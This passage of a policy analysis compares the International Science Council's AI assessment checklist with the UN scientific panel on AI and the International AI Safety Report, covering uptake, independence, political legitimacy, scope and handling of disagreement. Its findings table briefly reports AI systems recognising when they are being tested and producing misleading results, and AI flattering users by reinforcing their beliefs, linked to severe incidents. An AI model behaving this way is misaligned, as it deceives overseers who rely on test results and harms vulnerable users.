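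*An Evaluation Framework for National AI Regulation* (Prabhakar, R S and colleagues, 2026) uses scores, which the ISC avoided, but applies them to policies instead of technologies. Its 25 criteria are divided into sub-criteria, which an evaluator marks from 1 (a country's official documents contain no relevant provision) to 5 (they contain a detailed one). The consumer regulator could learn from a high score that its country has thorough rules on paper, but not whether those rules work or whether a particular agent is safe to sell. Prabhakar and colleagues are also more cautious than the ISC about validation, and say that several evaluators still need to test the instrument.

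One of their rules would be easy to add to the checklist. An evaluator who searches the documents and finds no provision scores the item 1, but one who cannot get enough information to judge marks it "not scorable" and leaves it out of the average. A regulator using the ISC's table could likewise record whether a blank means that a safeguard does not exist or that the company has not supplied the information.

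## Who has used the guide and how it compares with scientific panels on AI

Two general web searches found no government, regulator or company that had applied the checklist to a decision. This is weak evidence that nobody has, because the searches did not cover scholarly databases or news archives, and a ministry can download the spreadsheet without telling anyone. The International Science Council (ISC)'s own reporting is more informative, since the ISC would have good reason to mention any user it knew of.

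### Promotion, citation and use

The ISC has promoted the guide in several ways. Its launch notice offered the text "in the language of your choice", though it listed no translations, along with the editable spreadsheet. The ISC also planned to share the guide at a ministers' working lunch on AI during the OECD meeting of April 2024. The International Society for Digital Earth, an ISC member, reposted the notice. *Science and AI for the SDGs*, the ISC's slides for the UN's 2025 forum on science, technology and innovation, promoted the guide and spreadsheet again but included no example of anyone using them.

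The only citation found in the searches comes from the International Science Council itself. The head of its think tank mentions the 2023 discussion paper in the council's *Preparing National Research Ecosystems for AI* (2024).

The International Science Council's *Activity and Achievement Report* (2025), which covers October 2021 to December 2024, has a one-paragraph entry on the guide. The entry describes the guide's purpose and launch, repeats the claim that the taxonomy is validated, and names no users. Most neighbouring entries have a section on outcomes, some of which are specific. For example, the ISC credits a research programme on African cities with contributing to air-quality legislation in Kenya. The entry on the guide has no such section, but the guide had been out for only eight months when the reporting period ended.

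The International Science Council no longer mentioned the guide in its annual report for 2025, even in the list of that year's active projects. Its work on AI had moved to AI's effects on science. It studied how countries are bringing AI into their research systems, paying particular attention to gaps in infrastructure, data access and regulatory capacity in the Global South. It also published three short primers, on types of AI, on data and on the environmental impact of AI in science. This work is useful to an academy or a research council, but it would not help a consumer regulator decide what to do about a shopping agent.

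The ISC does report users when it knows of them. It publishes the Hazard Information Profiles, a set of standard hazard definitions, with the UN Office for Disaster Risk Reduction. According to the same annual report, the UN office uses the profiles in its system for tracking disaster losses, and the World Health Organization and an insurance-industry forum have used an earlier version in their own tools.

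The profiles are already the kind of common taxonomy that the ISC hoped the checklist would become. They had the advantage of a UN agency that jointly publishes them and needs them for its own work, and more than 100 users and reviewers helped test and refine the 2025 revision. Disaster statistics also depend on everyone classifying a flood in the same way, whereas a ministry can assess a chatbot well with its own list of questions.

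The ISC also offered the checklist for use in any formal assessments that emerged, and the UN has since set up a scientific panel to assess AI. In the *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026), the panel does not mention the checklist in the executive summary or in the account of how the panel worked.

### Questions and findings

The checklist contains questions rather than the findings of a scientific assessment. The table pairs five of the checklist's criteria with findings from the UN panel's executive summary.

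| Criterion | What the UN panel reports | What an official still has to find out |
|---|---|---|
| Mental health | Several severe incidents, including deaths, have links to AI that reinforces users' beliefs whether or not they are accurate | Whether this product flatters its users |
| Potential for human labour displacement | Technology can create new kinds of jobs, but this depends on investment in skills and institutions | Which local jobs are at risk and who would pay for retraining |
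| Digital divide | The United States has about 75% of the computing power in the world's top 500 AI supercomputers, and China has 15% | Whether the country could change supplier |
| System's level of autonomy | In one study, the length of certain software tasks that leading systems can complete doubled every four to seven months | Which steps this system takes without approval |
| Evaluation | Leading systems are getting better at recognising tests and producing misleading results | Whether the company's tests allowed for this |

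The panel's findings help an official interpret the answers. An official who knows that a system may detect when it is being tested will trust a company's test results less. But the findings concern AI in general, so the official still has to investigate the product.

The ISC could also use the panel's report to add rows to its checklist. In its executive summary, the panel raises deceptive agents and the risks of interactions between agents, and the checklist covers neither.

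One advantage of the checklist is that officials can use it before much evidence is available. The panel describes an "evidence dilemma", in which policymakers need evidence to make a decision but it may arrive too late. Before anyone has measured how much people rely on a new product, an official can use the checklist to ask whether they will come to rely on it too much, but may not be able to get an answer. The panel says that most countries, even many rich ones, lack the technical expertise to assess the most capable models. Those countries would have to leave many of the checklist's technical rows blank or accept what the company told them.

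### Two international assessments

Governments can now draw on two international assessments of AI. The older one, the International AI Safety Report, grew out of an initiative the British government led in 2023. *The Future of International Scientific Assessments of AI's Risks* (Pouget and Dennis, 2024) explains that the initiative was motivated by experience with problems such as climate change, which suggests that countries need a shared, science-based understanding before they can act together.

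More than 100 experts contributed to the latest edition, *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, 2026), which reviews the evidence on the capabilities and risks of general-purpose AI and on ways to make it safer. Twenty-nine countries, the UN, the OECD and the EU each nominated a representative to an advisory panel, but the experts, chaired by Yoshua Bengio, had full discretion over the content. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) lists the UK's AI Security Institute as its secretariat.

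The UN General Assembly created the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI on 26 August 2025, according to the United Nations. In February 2026 the Assembly appointed the panel's 40 members for three years from the Secretary-General's shortlist. They first met in March and published their preliminary report on 1 July, just before the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, a UN meeting of governments in Geneva. The panel must produce a summary report every year and may add shorter briefs on particular themes. It covers both the benefits and the risks of AI, on subjects ranging from health and farming to jobs, child safety and democracy. Its reports should be relevant to policy but must not prescribe it.

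Bengio co-chairs the UN panel with Maria Ressa, a Filipino journalist who won the Nobel Peace Prize. Amandeep Singh Gill, now the UN's Under-Secretary-General for Digital and Emerging Technologies, coordinates the panel's secretariat. In the guide, the International Science Council thanks Bengio and Gill for their part in the consultation. Their participation does not show that the guide influenced either assessment.

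### Independence and political legitimacy

Governments have more reason to listen to a panel they appointed, but such a panel has to show that governments do not control it. Tucker, Dignum and colleagues (2026), researchers at Umeå University in Sweden, argue in *The UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report* that the UN panel has not yet shown this. Virginia Dignum sat on the UN advisory body that recommended creating the panel.

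Tucker and colleagues point out that governments appoint the panel's members and that its reports must be ready for a political meeting whose date it does not control. The panel names its donors (the governments of Germany, Japan and Spain, and the Omidyar Network Fund, a private fund whose wealth came from technology), but not the amounts they gave or any conditions they set. It also publishes no declarations of members' interests. By contrast, the European Medicines Agency puts such declarations in a searchable database, and the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) has a committee that reviews them in confidence. Tucker and colleagues do not claim that anyone has captured the panel. They want it to publish its members' interests and set up a committee to manage conflicts of interest. They also want pooled funding and a clear separation from the UN technology office that houses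 its secretariat, because that office has its own policy aims.

Tucker and colleagues say it is unclear whether governments can filter the panel's findings, as they do when they approve the IPCC's summary for policymakers line by line. In its report, the panel partly answers this question, stating that it had full discretion over what to include. Its members have also promised not to take instructions from any government.

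The criticism about interests is stronger. The United Nations' *Panel Members* includes short biographies, which show that members work for Microsoft, Google DeepMind, Meta and Salesforce, among others. The biographies disclose more than the report does, but they do not cover shareholdings or consulting income.

The ISC appears to do better on independence from industry, but its guide has no declarations of interest either and does not identify who paid for the work. The ISC has since called for others to disclose their funding sources and conflicts of interest, in a 2025 position on research funding.

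The ISC's guide has much less political legitimacy than the UN panel. No government appointed its two drafters, and its list of people consulted includes no one from institutions in Africa, Latin America or China. The UN panel has eight members from African countries, four from Latin America and the Caribbean, and two from China, although some of them work elsewhere. The panel also presents its findings at a meeting set up for governments to discuss AI, while the ISC has to persuade each government to read the guide. Political legitimacy matters less for a checklist than for an assessment, because a regulator can judge for itself whether a question is useful but has to take many scientific findings on trust.

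### Breadth and depth

The International AI Safety Report has the narrowest scope of the three, so its experts can examine each risk in more depth. The UN panel's mandate is almost as broad as the checklist, at least for AI. Because the panel had only about three months between its first meeting and its report, it chose to focus on some of the most pressing opportunities and risks.

Tucker and colleagues object that the panel does not explain how it chose its subjects. They think it gives too much space to the most advanced models and catastrophic risks, and too little to the everyday harms and inequalities that existing systems cause. They add that this emphasis matches the research interests of some of the panel's best-known members. The executive summary only partly supports their criticism of the emphasis, because it also covers sexual deepfakes, mental health, job losses and the uneven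 spread of AI between countries. But they are right that a reader cannot tell why one subject received more attention than another.

The ISC avoids this problem by giving no criterion priority. But every user then has to set priorities alone, probably with less expertise than a panel of 40 specialists. An official with a week to assess a product will hurry through some of the 74 rows, and nobody outside the ministry will know which ones or why. The ministry could publish its completed table with a short reason for each row it set aside.

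Both approaches also depend on information from companies. Tucker and colleagues note that the panel warns about developers assessing their own systems, but relies heavily on evidence from developers and groups close to them for its claims about what AI can do. A ministry using the checklist would have the same problem, because the company holds most of the information needed to fill in the technical rows. The checklist has a row on whether methods exist for evaluating a system's output, but none on who carried out the evaluation.

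### Consensus and open disagreement

The UN panel's mandate is to document where scientists disagree as well as where they agree. The panel calls its report "a broad consensus" and says it does not expect any member to endorse every point. Tucker and colleagues quote this as "no member endorses every point", which is a stronger claim. Their objection still holds, because readers learn that members had reservations but not what those reservations were. Tucker and colleagues want the panel to set out competing views with the evidence for each, and to state how confident it is in its conclusions.

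Such disclaimers are common in work with many authors, and Pouget and Dennis's own paper has a similar one. They are less satisfactory from a body whose job includes recording disagreement, because a minister deciding whether to restrict AI agents would want to know how many panel members doubted a finding.

A checklist needs much less agreement, because economists who disagree about whether AI will destroy jobs can easily agree that a ministry should ask about jobs. This is a strength of the ISC's approach, and it may be why two drafters could revise the whole list within six months. But the ISC does little to show where experts disagree, since its table has no column for recording their different answers to the same question. A ministry that consulted several experts would need to add one, or the completed table would make their advice look more certain than it was.

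### Technologies other than AI

In February 2026, the month the General Assembly appointed the UN panel, Rees, Sondhi and VijayRaghavan returned to their 2023 proposal for a G20 panel. They wanted the major powers to have a shared understanding, and the UN panel, which has two members each from the United States and China, could provide some of it for AI.

The three scientists had proposed a panel on technological change in general, but both new assessments are about AI. A regulator considering an engineered soil microbe could still use the social half of the ISC's checklist, but neither assessment would help answer the checklist's questions.
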